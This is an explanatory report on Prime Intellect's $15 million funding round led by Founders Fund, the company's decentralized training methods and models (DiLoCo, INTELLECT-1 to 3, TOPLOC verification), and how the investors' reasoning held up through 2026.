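# Prime Intellect's $15 Million Founders Fund Round and the Oversight of Decentralized AI Training

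## The round: amount, investors, dates and terms

Prime Intellect is a San Francisco company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) and develops ways to train AI models on machines in many places. Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann founded it in 2023, according to *Prime Intellect*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. On February 28, 2025, the company announced that it had raised $15 million, with the venture capital firm Founders Fund as the main investor.

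Investors in the round backed the idea that people and companies with hardware in different countries could jointly train a model that would otherwise need a large data center. Some government rules for AI, and many proposed ones, use computing power to find or measure the training of powerful models. Regulators may find such rules harder to apply if training can move from a few large sites to scattered machines.

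### Basic terms

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Most training is done on GPUs (graphics processing units), specialized chips that carry out many calculations at once. "Compute" means the processing power used to train or run a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total FLOP measures the size of a training run.

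Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In it, a model learns from a large body of data, for example by predicting the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the answers, and training changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the finished parameters for anyone to download.

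Distributed training means training one model on machines at several sites, whoever owns them. Decentralized training is the case where the machines belong to many independent contributors and communicate over the ordinary internet.

Startups raise money in rounds, in which investors buy shares or a right to future shares. A lead investor negotiates the terms and normally invests the most, and the others join on similar terms. The seed round is a company's first substantial round, often raised when it has a team and an early product but little revenue. A Series A is the larger round that usually comes next, and a seed extension is extra money raised between the two. The valuation is the price the terms put on the whole company.

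### The seed round of April 2024

Prime Intellect's first announced funding was a $5.5 million seed round. On April 23, 2024, Rowe (2024) reported in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* that the round had closed a few weeks earlier. Two crypto investment firms, Distributed Global and CoinFund, co-led it. Compound and Collab+Currency also invested, as did Juan Benet with Protocol Labs, the company behind the data-storage network Filecoin.

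Prime Intellect (2024) also listed more than twenty angel investors in its launch post. Many came from crypto companies, including Erik Voorhees of the exchange ShapeShift and Ben Fielding of Gensyn, which also works on decentralized training. Two from the AI industry also invested in the next round: Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers.

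The mixture matched the founders' own careers. Hagemann had built software for distributed training at the German AI developer Aleph Alpha. Weisser had led product and AI work at Molecule, a platform for intellectual property in drug research, and had helped to start VitaDAO, a collective that applies crypto methods to the funding of science. Their plan had four steps:

1. gather GPUs from many suppliers into one marketplace;
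2. develop software for training across separate clusters of machines;
3. train open models with it;
4. launch a protocol, that is, a shared set of technical rules, through which contributors would own the models collectively.

At the time of the seed round, only the first step, the marketplace, had produced anything customers could use. In a press release, Prime Intellect (2024) described a test version with supply from more than ten cloud providers. The training software was still to come, so the seed investors were funding a plan. By the time it announced the $15 million round, the company had trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across three continents.

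### The $15 million round and its investors

Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025) puts the company's total funding after the round at "over $20M". The earlier $5.5 million and the new $15 million add up to $20.5 million, which is consistent with that total and makes another sizeable investment in between unlikely.

The fullest list of participants from the time is in *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025), which the crypto news site ChainCatcher published on March 1. The table compares that list with the names in the seed announcement and those on the company's page as of April 2026.

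| Participant in the $15 million round | Affiliation | Also in the seed announcement | On the company's page in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (lead) | Venture capital firm | No | Yes |
| Menlo Ventures | Venture capital firm | No | Yes |
| Andrej Karpathy | EurekaAI; earlier Tesla and OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Clem Delangue | Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Dylan Patel | SemiAnalysis | Yes | Yes |
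| Tri Dao | Together AI, a cloud provider for open models | No | Yes |
| Emad Mostaque | Stability AI, a developer of image models | No | Yes |
| Jake Medwell | 8VC, a venture capital firm he co-founded | No | Yes |
| Balaji Srinivasan | Network School | No | No |
| Brendan McCord | Cosmos Institute | No | No |
| Sandeep Nailwal | Polygon, a blockchain network | No | No |

The affiliations identify the people on the list and do not show that their companies invested. Delangue's name, for example, is not evidence that Hugging Face holds shares. The list is also incomplete, because both versions end by mentioning other investors without naming them. It includes none of the firms that financed the seed round, but any of them may be among the unnamed investors.

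Menlo Ventures is also a large investor in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and does not release them as open-weight models. According to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026), the firm first invested in Anthropic in 2023, led its Series D round a year later and has joined every round since. In July 2024 the two companies launched the Anthology Fund, a $100 million program for young AI companies. Anthropic said at the launch that Menlo finances the fund. Anthropic contributes access to its products and research and $25,000 in credits for its models. Taking Anthology money does not make Anthropic a shareholder in the startup.

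Menlo probably invested in Prime Intellect through the Anthology Fund. In October 2025, *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* (Das, 2025) listed Prime Intellect among the Anthology companies but did not give the round or the amount. Before then, the $15 million round was the only one in which either company had publicly named Menlo as a participant.

It is unclear when Menlo Ventures joined the round. Its *Unveiling the First Cohort of Anthology Fund-Backed AI Startups* (2024), published that December, covers 18 companies. Prime Intellect is not among the ten named, and the descriptions of the other eight (a medical scribe, a construction-management tool and so on) do not fit it. Menlo may have joined after the list came out, or it may have left Prime Intellect off until the startup was ready to announce the investment. Menlo Ventures' *Inside Anthology Day* (2025) puts most initial investments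 from the fund below $1.5 million. If Prime Intellect was typical, Menlo supplied less than a tenth of the round.

### When the deal took place

The round was announced on February 28, 2025, but the investors seem to have committed earlier. Bridget Harris, who works on crypto investments at Founders Fund, discussed the deal on the technology show TBPN on March 4, 2025. A written summary of the interview, TBPN Digest's *Founders Fund's Bridget Harris breaks down the Prime Intellect raise* (2025), dates the deal to October or November 2024 and adds that the firm had made no new crypto investment in the roughly five months since. Five months before the broadcast would be early October.

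Sacra, however, says the round closed in February 2025. Both dates could be right, because a lead investor often agrees to terms well before the last participant signs and the company announces the round. Or Sacra may have used the month of the announcement as the closing date. The earlier date comes from a better source, an investor in the firm that led the deal, but it is taken from a summary, not a transcript.

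The date affects what the money could have paid for. According to TBPN Digest, Founders Fund contacted Prime Intellect after the company had shown a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained across three continents, so the new investors did not finance that experiment, whichever date is right. If the money arrived in February 2025, it was too late for INTELLECT-1 and everything else the announcement presents as finished, such as METAGENE-1, a biological model for detecting pandemics early, and TOPLOC, a method for checking that a remote machine has run a model correctly. If it arrived in October 2024, it may have helped with some of these projects. Even then, the $15 million would not measure the cost of INTELLECT-1, because other contributors supplied computing resources for the run.

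INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, came out in May 2025, after both dates. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025) gives its training cost as roughly $100,000. That is less than one percent of the round, so most of the $15 million must have been available for salaries, other research and the marketplace. The size of the round does not indicate what any one of the company's models cost to train.

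### Two versions of the announcement

Prime Intellect's page about the round is still dated February 28, 2025, but its text in April 2026 differs from what outlets reported at the time. ChainCatcher described a company building "a peer-to-peer protocol focused on computation and intelligence" for collectively creating and sharing open-source AI. In a peer-to-peer system, participants deal with one another directly, without a central operator. Phoenix Group used almost the same words in *Prime Intellect raises 15M in a funding round*, a post on the social platform of the crypto exchange Binance, and linked to the company's announcement. Because the two descriptions are so similar, the wording very probably came from Prime Intellect.

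The April 2026 text does not mention the protocol. There the company says it is creating "the full stack for open superintelligence", meaning all the hardware access and software a customer needs to train and run advanced models. An undated Binance post by Crypto PM, apparently a paraphrase of the original, suggests smaller changes too. It has the heading "Scaling Open + Decentralized AI", where the later page has "Democratized". The post's list of next steps includes a marketplace where developers could earn money from their models, and collective ownership for contributors. The corresponding list on Prime Intellect's page has hosted evaluations, dedicated inference (running finished models for customers) and infrastructure for RL.

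The later page omits three investors: Srinivasan, McCord and Nailwal. This does not mean that they withdrew, since the page's list ends with "many others", and Sacra's profile, which covers events up to October 2026, still lists Srinivasan and Nailwal as investors in the round. Prime Intellect has given no public reason for the change. A wish to play down crypto would explain why it removed Nailwal, whose company runs a blockchain, and perhaps Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase. It explains McCord's removal less well, because the Cosmos Institute is not a crypto organization.

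The reports from March 2025 are a better guide to what Prime Intellect was promising when it announced the round than its current page, which better reflects how the company later wanted to describe itself. The page's phrase "open superintelligence stack" is also the slogan of the company's July 2026 funding announcement.

### Undisclosed and disputed terms

Prime Intellect did not publish a valuation for the 2025 round or the amount that each participant paid, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the company Founders Fund acquired. For the next round, Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026) reported $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which implies that the new investors bought about 13 percent of the company if the valuation includes their money.

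It is also unknown whether the investors obtained rights to future tokens. A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and a network can use tokens to pay contributors or give them a share in it. Investors in crypto startups often negotiate for a portion of any future tokens, since the value of a successful network can end up with token holders instead of the company's shareholders. CoinFund explained its seed investment in *Democratizing access to AI development*, where it praised a plan to let developers "tokenize their models for collective ownership". It did not say there whether it would receive tokens, and neither Founders Fund nor Prime Intellect has disclosed a token arrangement for the $15 million.

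Sources disagree on what to call the round. Sacra classes it as a seed extension, while Exa's *How Much Did Prime Intellect Raise*, a directory entry, calls it a Series A. Prime Intellect's own usage favors Sacra's label. In July 2026 the company called its $130 million round a Series A, in *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, and companies normally have only one Series A.

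Nasdaq Private Market's *Prime Intellect Stock*, a page from a marketplace for shares in unlisted companies, has no entry for early 2025. It lists three classes of Series A shares from December 2025, worth $35 million, $24 million and $6 million, and a fourth from June 2026, worth $82 million. edgar.tools' *Prime Intellect raises $82.5M in private equity offering* (2026) summarizes a regulatory filing that agrees with the June figure. The four classes total about $147 million, which is $17 million more than the Series A the company announced.

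One explanation is that some of the earlier investors had bought rights to future shares, which are common at the seed stage, and that these converted into Series A stock in December 2025. The $15 million would then have been seed money when the company raised it, even if the investors who provided it now hold Series A shares. This is an inference from rounded totals, and Prime Intellect has not said which instrument it used.

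## How Prime Intellect trained models across continents

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the ordinary internet, which is impractical with standard methods, by using a method that lets distant machines exchange data far less often. Its next model, INTELLECT-2, was trained in a way that inherently needs less exchange. The company trained INTELLECT-3, the largest of the three, on a single conventional cluster.

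### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers commonly spread training over many machines by giving each one a full copy of the model and a different portion of the data. At every step, each machine processes some of its data and computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, measuring how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's errors. The machines average their gradients and make the same change to every copy. None of them can begin the next step until the gradients have been shared and averaged.

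The gradient that the GPUs exchange has as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters, it takes up 40 gigabytes (GB) at 32 bits (four bytes) per number. The fastest data center networks carry 3.2 terabits per second, enough to send 40 GB in a tenth of a second. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, report connection speeds of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second between their sites. At those speeds the same transfer takes between 80 seconds and almost 11 minutes, while computing one step of their run took about 23 seconds. If the GPUs had exchanged gradients after every step, they would have spent most of their time waiting.

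### DiLoCo and OpenDiLoCo

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to exchange updates much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method (the name is short for Distributed Low-Communication) that works in rounds:

1. All k sites start round t with the same parameters, θ(t−1).
2. Each site i trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data and arrives at new parameters, θᵢ(t).
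3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences: Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σᵢ [θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)].
4. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared model: θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t)). Every site then starts the next round from the result.

An optimizer is a rule for turning a gradient into a change to the parameters. If the outer optimizer only subtracted Δ(t), the new shared model would be the average of the sites' models. Plain averaging performed poorly in the tests, so DiLoCo uses momentum, which also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds.

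Only the third step uses the slow links, so the traffic falls by a factor of H. Prime Intellect later reduced it again by rounding each number in the differences to one of 256 values, which takes 8 bits to send instead of 32. The table shows these reductions for a model with 10 billion parameters.

| Method | Data per 100 steps | Transfer time at 4 Gb/s | Transfer time at 0.5 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
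| H = 1, 32-bit numbers | 4,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 17.8 hours |
| H = 100, 32-bit numbers | 40 GB | 80 seconds | 10.7 minutes |
| H = 100, 8-bit numbers | 10 GB | 20 seconds | 2.7 minutes |

These figures count one copy of the update. In practice, the machines pass pieces of it around a ring, which nearly doubles the data each one sends but doesn't change the ratios. Together, the two savings reduce the data sent by a factor of 400. Many developers already use 16-bit gradients in conventional training, and compared with that, the factor would be 200.

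Training alone for long stretches could make the model worse, since the sites' copies of it diverge. Douillard and colleagues found little sign of this in models of up to 400 million parameters. In their main experiment, eight sites trained a 150-million-parameter model with H = 500. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a conventional run with the same compute and data. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text more accurately. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

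Prime Intellect's open version gave less favorable results. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) repeated the 150-million-parameter experiment from scratch and got a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for conventional training. DiLoCo caught up with conventional training only at the end of 88,000 steps, and eight sites were a poor use of compute in a shorter run. They then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four servers. Conventional training reached a perplexity of 10.52, DiLoCo with H = 125 reached 10.76, and DiLoCo with H = 500 reached 11.14. They think the last result was poor because the run had fewer steps, and so fewer exchanges, than the smaller experiment.

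For the test over real distances, they placed the four servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. (These sites are on two continents, not three, as the summary of the Founders Fund interview on TBPN states for this model.) The servers trained independently for about 67 minutes at a time, then took five minutes to exchange updates, so communication took up 6.9 percent of the time. This test used H = 500, the setting that had given the worse model. With H = 125 and the same five-minute exchange, communication would have taken up about 23 percent of the time.

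### INTELLECT-1: pretraining on three continents

INTELLECT-1 was about nine times larger, with 10 billion parameters and the same design as Meta's Llama 3 models. Prime Intellect pretrained it from October 10 to November 22, 2024, on one trillion text tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Most of the text came from web pages, with some code and mathematics. Thirty providers lent hardware, including Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis, the companies of investors Delangue and Patel. Up to 14 servers, with a total of 112 H100s, ran at once in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia. The team set H to a cautious 100.

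The announcement of the $15 million round claimed that training across the globe can be as efficient as training at a single site. Jaghouar and colleagues measured efficiency in two ways. Compute utilization is the share of time the machines are not communicating with one another. Model FLOPS utilization (MFU) is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed used for the model's own calculations.

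| Location of the servers | Median time per exchange | Compute utilization | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without any exchange | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The claim nearly holds within the United States but not across three continents, where a run at 83 percent of full speed takes about a fifth longer. Elsewhere in the report, the team puts communication at 2 to 10 percent of training time, but 469 seconds of communication after every 38 minutes of computing is 17 percent.

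Large data centers lose time too. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a 2025 survey of decentralized training, gives an MFU of 38 to 43 percent for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. INTELLECT-1's MFU was just below that range worldwide and within it in the United States. But Meta had to coordinate 16,000 GPUs, which is much harder than coordinating 112.

The utilization figures also leave out interruptions. Whenever a new server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. Losing one server did little harm, but when four out of 12 disappeared at once, the team restarted from a saved copy. Training was about 80 percent complete at step 74,700, which implies about 93,000 steps in all. At the reported speeds, computing and exchanging updates would have taken about 30 days, but the run lasted 42, which suggests that interruptions added roughly 12 days. Only around 60 percent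 of the calendar time went into computing. Conventional runs also break down, so not all of the lost time is due to distance.

Neither measure shows how much the model learned from each calculation. Measuring that would require training a second 10-billion-parameter model conventionally on the same data, which Prime Intellect did not do. The nearest comparisons are Meta's first LLaMA models from 2023, which were also trained on about a trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5, between LLaMA-7B (35.1) and LLaMA-13B (46.9). On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 72.3, below both LLaMA models (78.2 and 81.1). The training data differed, so DiLoCo may not have contributed to the gap. INTELLECT-1 was also well behind the best open-weight models of its time, as the team acknowledged, but those models had been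 trained on roughly ten times as much text.

The method becomes harder to use as models grow, because the updates grow too and every site must be able to train a complete copy. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 GB, which fits in one server with eight H100s (640 GB). A 100-billion-parameter model needs 1,600 GB, so each contributor would need a small cluster. Adding more contributors does not solve this, and in the DiLoCo experiments the gains from doing so shrank beyond eight sites.

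### INTELLECT-2: contributors write the answers

INTELLECT-2 avoided much of this problem because it was an RL run on a finished model. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports several runs over two weeks. Anyone with suitable hardware could contribute it. The paper's acknowledgments list 18 contributors, mostly by online handle, and at least one appears to be an author of the paper.

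Each step of the training went as follows:

1. Relay servers sent the latest parameters, 62 GB in all, to the contributors' machines. This took 14 minutes on average.
2. Each machine received problems that it could not choose, generated answers and scored them. For code, scoring meant running the program against tests.
3. It uploaded the answers together with a short record of the calculation behind them.
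4. Validators, machines that the company trusted, checked the uploads. If they found a violation, the system rejected the file and expelled the machine.
5. A central training cluster updated the model from the accepted answers, 4,096 per step, and passed the new version to the relays.

The fourth step matters because a contributor could save money by running a smaller model or a less precise version of the right one. Prime Intellect uses *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) to catch this. As a language model writes, it computes a long list of internal values for every token. Once every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine records the 128 largest values in the last layer, compressed to 258 bytes. The validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares its own values with the record. This check is up to 100 times faster than writing the answer because the validator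 can process all the tokens at once.

Different GPUs round numbers differently, so even a correct record never matches perfectly. Rounding affects large values least, so TOPLOC uses those, and it allows the order of magnitude to be wrong for up to 38 of the 128 values. In the tests, correct runs had at most 28 such mismatches, while changing the prompt produced at least 67. TOPLOC caught every swapped model, altered prompt and forbidden change of precision that the team tried, and raised no false alarms.

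It has known gaps. Ong and colleagues expect very small changes to a model or prompt to be much harder to detect. A cheat could also write the answer with a small model and run the large one over it once to produce a valid record. For INTELLECT-2, the validators therefore also checked whether the large model would plausibly have chosen the answer's tokens. The checks on scores seem weaker. Jaghouar and colleagues mention only that reported scores had to lie within fixed limits, so a machine that marked its own wrong answer as correct might have gone unnoticed.

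Contributors supplied computing power but had no control over the training. The cluster that updated the model, the validators, the relays and the software that assigned work all remained centralized, and the team called the work-assignment software a potential single point of failure. Outside machines still did roughly four-fifths of the computation, because they generated the answers, which took about 4.5 times as many FLOP as updating the model.

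RL suits slow links because the contributors never have to combine gradients. They download the model and send back text without waiting for one another. Their copy can also be slightly out of date, since an answer from an older version is still useful if it can be scored. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on answers from versions up to four steps old worked as well as training on answers from the current version. INTELLECT-2 used answers two steps old. While the central cluster spent about 22 minutes on one step, the contributors were already downloading parameters and writing answers for a later one, so the cluster's GPUs were rarely idle. Writing answers also takes much less memory than training, so some consumer GPUs can do it. Pretraining has no comparable task to hand out, because nearly all of the work is computing updates.

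The decentralized system worked, but training on it produced only small gains. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 76.6 for QwQ-32B, and 67.8 against 66.1 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The two models were level on AIME 2025, and INTELLECT-2 was slightly worse at following instructions. It also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, one of the aims of the training. The team attributes the small gains to the extensive RL that QwQ-32B had already been through, which left little room for improvement. That is plausible, but it means the run is good evidence that decentralized RL is possible and only weak evidence that it produces better models.

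### INTELLECT-3: back to one cluster

In November 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active for any one token. Instead of pretraining a model, the company again started from an existing one, this time GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Z.ai (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). It first trained the model on example answers, most of them written by other AI models, and then used RL on mathematics, programming, science, logic, web research and software tasks.

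All of this took place over two months, including trial runs, on one cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 64 servers joined by a 400 Gb/s data center network. For the RL stage the team used 60 of the servers, 16 to update the model and 44 to write answers. The team divided the work as it had for INTELLECT-2, but without outside contributors.

INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.3 on a newer version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 84.6 and 61.5 for Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model. These gains are larger than INTELLECT-2's gains over QwQ-32B, but they do not show that training on a single cluster produces better models, because the base model, the data and the amount of training also changed.

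Senghaas and colleagues do not explain why they gave up decentralized training. Their stated aim was to give independent researchers and small companies RL tools closer to those of the leading labs, and a model trained in one place serves that aim equally well. In a statement published by Intel Capital, the chipmaker's investment arm, Prime Intellect argues that pretraining concentrated advanced AI in a few labs, whereas RL lets other companies train models for their own products. This argument fits the company's turn toward business customers and helps explain why it built on another developer's model, but does not explain why it trained the model at a single site.

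Prime Intellect probably trained INTELLECT-3 on one cluster partly for technical reasons. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 212 GB, far more than a consumer GPU can hold. Sending it out at the speed of INTELLECT-2's relays would take 48 minutes, about twice as long as one training step. The team also updated the parameters while the model was still generating answers, and without this each step took more than twice as long. Such frequent updates are much easier on a fast local network. A decentralized run may still have been possible, since the training accepted answers from parameters several versions old and the team describes its software as able to work across several clusters. But using one cluster was simpler, and Prime Intellect had access to one.

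Prime Intellect's newest model in the series as of December 2026 appears to be *INTELLECT-3.1*, which is INTELLECT-3 with additional RL. The company also relies on other developers' models for some of its work. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Prime Agent, ran on GLM-5.3 when it rewrote its own software in the fall of 2026.

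## Why the investors said they invested, and how those reasons held up

Founders Fund justified its investment largely by the promise of distributed training. Nine months after announcing the round, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3, which it had trained on a single cluster. The founders' broader promise was a network that its contributors would own together. The company has since grown quickly by renting out GPUs and selling training tools to businesses, but the plan for shared ownership has made little visible progress.

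### Founders Fund's case

Bridget Harris gave the firm's reasons in the TBPN interview of March 2025, which TBPN Digest paraphrases.

Harris had seen most projects combining AI and crypto as copies of existing products with a token attached. Founders Fund was looking for companies whose products were far better with crypto than without it. Harris gave the example of Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Older prediction markets had few traders and expensive currency conversion, and customers could reverse their payments. Harris thought crypto had solved these problems.

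Prime Intellect stood out because Weisser and Hagemann were working on distributed training itself. Harris considered OpenDiLoCo a large step forward for training across distant sites. The company also had a marketplace where data centers, startups and individuals could sell time on idle GPUs. The buyers would be AI startups, independent developers and labs that needed extra capacity for short periods. Crypto would let buyers and sellers settle payments across borders and currencies without a compute broker's markup.

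These arguments support one another, but any one of them could fail while the others held. Distributed training makes scattered GPUs more valuable because one customer can combine them for a large run. Without distributed training, a marketplace can still rent out each machine or cluster separately, and customers can pay by card or bank transfer.

Harris named Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis, the companies of investors Delangue and Patel, as examples of suppliers with idle GPUs. In *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, an early 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Weisser said that everyone who had lent compute so far had done so in kind, and described them as friends and sponsors. Their help showed goodwill toward the project, but it didn't show that owners of idle GPUs could earn enough from the marketplace to make selling worthwhile.

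### What the other investors have said

Delangue, Patel and Tri Dao do not appear to have explained their investments publicly. Menlo Ventures describes Prime Intellect's marketplace and distributed training in its online portfolio but does not say there why it invested.

In August 2025, Andrej Karpathy praised the company's Environments Hub, a public collection of environments for reinforcement learning, in a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025). An environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a web shop, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Karpathy called the hub "a great effort/idea" and recalled urging someone to build one earlier that year. He wrote the post six months after the round and did not mention his investment or decentralized training, so it does not show why he invested.

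In the same post, Karpathy said he was "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically" because he distrusts the scoring rules it depends on and doubts that people learn intellectual tasks this way. He expected environments to remain useful even if a better training method replaced RL. His doubts matter more for Prime Intellect's current business than for its early 2025 plan, since it now sells RL as a service.

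### The founders' plan for ownership

Weisser told Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably arrive within a decade. He thought the biggest risk was "full centralization of superintelligence by a few nation states and big tech giants". Hagemann agreed that the most dangerous outcome would be a single superintelligence under one party's control.

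Their answer was a permissionless network, which anyone can join without approval. People would contribute compute to it, earn money when others used that compute, and own part of the network. Weisser modeled it on Ethereum, a blockchain that no single company operates. Prime Intellect was an ordinary Delaware corporation, but a nonprofit foundation would govern the network and give grants to outside developers. The company would then be one of many contributors.

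Labenz asked whether this meant a token that contributors could resell. Weisser said the aim was a "fully tokenized" system but avoided committing to a timetable. He imagined a currency backed by compute that would give holders access to processing power and AI models. He thought it would hold its value better than government money or Bitcoin because people could put it to use.

Collective ownership of this kind could still be concentrated. If stakes depended only on the compute supplied, a company lending 10,000 GPUs would receive a stake 1,250 times as large as someone lending a server with eight. The largest stakes could go to the technology companies and governments whose power worried the founders. Prime Intellect said in its 2024 press release that people could also earn ownership by contributing code, data, capital or expertise. That might spread the stakes more widely, but someone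 would have to decide how much code is worth a day of GPU time. A cap on each participant's stake would require a way to stop one owner from joining under many names. Weisser said the team was still working out the details of the foundation.

### How shareholders could profit from a shared network

Founders Fund and the other investors invested in the company, not the future network, so they needed a way for shareholders to profit from the network's success. Sacra's *Community-Owned AI Model Platform* describes three: a markup on GPU rentals, fees for coordinating work on the network, and a financial interest in successful models built there. Tokens reserved for the company or its investors would be another.

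Each of these can create a conflict between shareholders and token holders. Suppose a customer pays $100 for computing and the owner of the GPUs receives $85. The remaining $15 can go to the company as a fee or to the network's token holders, so a larger fee leaves less for token holders. The company could also sell the same service directly and keep the whole $15, which gives it a reason to put its best features into its own products. Tokens set aside for investors would reduce the share left for people who supply machines.

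Competition would limit how far the company could favor its shareholders. Weisser said anyone would be free to fork the system by copying the software and running a separate version. High fees would therefore drive contributors away. But the same freedom limits what a successful network can earn for anyone, including token holders. A stake in an open-weight model has a similar weakness, because it is worth money only if customers pay for a hosted version, a license or some related service.

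### The marketplace grew, with little sign of crypto

The marketplace is the part of Harris's case that has held up best. In early 2025 it already offered Nvidia's H200 GPUs for $1.49 an hour, according to Labenz. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) reports that by July 2026 customers could buy capacity for running models from more than 50 data centers through an auction-like system. Sacra also describes Liquid Compute, a service that lets customers offer their spare reserved GPUs to others and reclaim them later. This is close to Harris's idea of selling idle GPUs, although the sellers are Prime Intellect's customers, not independent owners.

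Individuals seem to play a much smaller part than the founders expected. When it launched the INTELLECT-2 run in April 2025, Prime Intellect said a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough to take part. A month later, according to TBPN Digest, Weisser said carmakers and phone manufacturers had asked about earning money from idle chips in their products, though no such arrangement was operating yet. Sacra and SiliconANGLE describe a marketplace supplied by cloud providers and data centers.

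The GPU market also changed. Weisser argued in early 2025 that GPUs were becoming easier to rent for short periods. For years before that, a startup that needed 1,000 of them had to sign a two-year contract. But Dell Technologies Capital, the computer maker's venture arm, described a severe shortage when it explained its 2026 investment. *Prime Intellect: Building the Open Super Intelligence Stack* (Malik, 2026) described the supply of compute as "nowhere near demand". In a shortage, fewer GPUs sit idle, and the marketplace helps customers mainly by finding them any capacity at all.

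Harris's argument about payments has the least support. Prime Intellect handles billing between customers and providers and marks up the rentals, which Sacra compares to what a broker does. Harris had expected crypto to remove the broker's margin, but the company now appears to earn that margin itself. Neither the company's 2026 funding announcement nor Malik's account mentions crypto payments. Some customers may still pay in crypto, but there is no sign that they choose the service for that reason. Prime Intellect does not appear to meet Harris's own test for a crypto success, which is whether crypto makes the product far better.

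### No token or foundation so far

As of December 2026, Prime Intellect does not appear to have issued a token or established the foundation, but it did build a first version of the network. The *INTELLECT-2 Technical Report* lists a "Protocol Testnet", a trial system for pooling and coordinating compute from around the world, among the software behind the 2025 run. The testnet showed that outsiders' machines could join and receive work, but it did not test whether outsiders could own a model or share its income.

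Prime Intellect seems to have shifted its focus soon afterward. Its blog listed 17 posts between August 2025 and early June 2026, and none of the titles mentions distributed or collaborative training, a token or a foundation. The titles concern environments, agents, partnerships with Nvidia and others, and Lab, a service for training customers' models. The main menu on a company page from October 2026 lists training, inference, compute and research. The page, by Thomas and colleagues, also reports more than 300,000 downloads of Prime Agent since August.

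Prime Intellect has not publicly abandoned the idea, and it could be working on it without any sign in titles or menus. Sacra's profile still includes tokenized ownership of models as a way for the company to expand, but lists its current revenue sources as GPU rentals, managed training, inference and sandboxes (isolated environments in which agents can run code).

The new customers may be one reason for the delay, though Prime Intellect has given no explanation. A business that trains a model on its own data usually wants to control that model and keep it from competitors, so it has little use for shared ownership.

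### The Series A and its different reasons

In July 2026 Prime Intellect announced a $130 million Series A at a valuation of $1 billion. Radical Ventures led the round, joined by Nvidia's venture arm, Intel Capital, Dell Technologies Capital and Iconiq. Intel Capital's announcement, *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, also mentions unnamed "existing investors", so it is unclear whether Founders Fund invested again.

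The new investors were mainly interested in the market of companies that train AI agents for their own work. In *Prime Intellect: Owning the Learning Loop*, Katz (2026) explained Radical Ventures' reasoning. Like Prime Intellect, Katz argued that RL lets companies train models for their own products. This requires compute, environments, evaluations and software that few companies can assemble themselves, and Prime Intellect sells all of them. Malik added that technically skilled customers had returned with more work after their first projects. Malik expected the market, already worth several billion dollars a year, to grow tenfold in three to five years.

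| | Case made in early 2025 | Case made in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main technical advantage | Training across distant sites | RL and deployment tools in one service |
| Source of compute | Idle GPUs, including those of individuals | Large clusters available on demand |
| Owner of the trained model | Contributors to the network | The customer |
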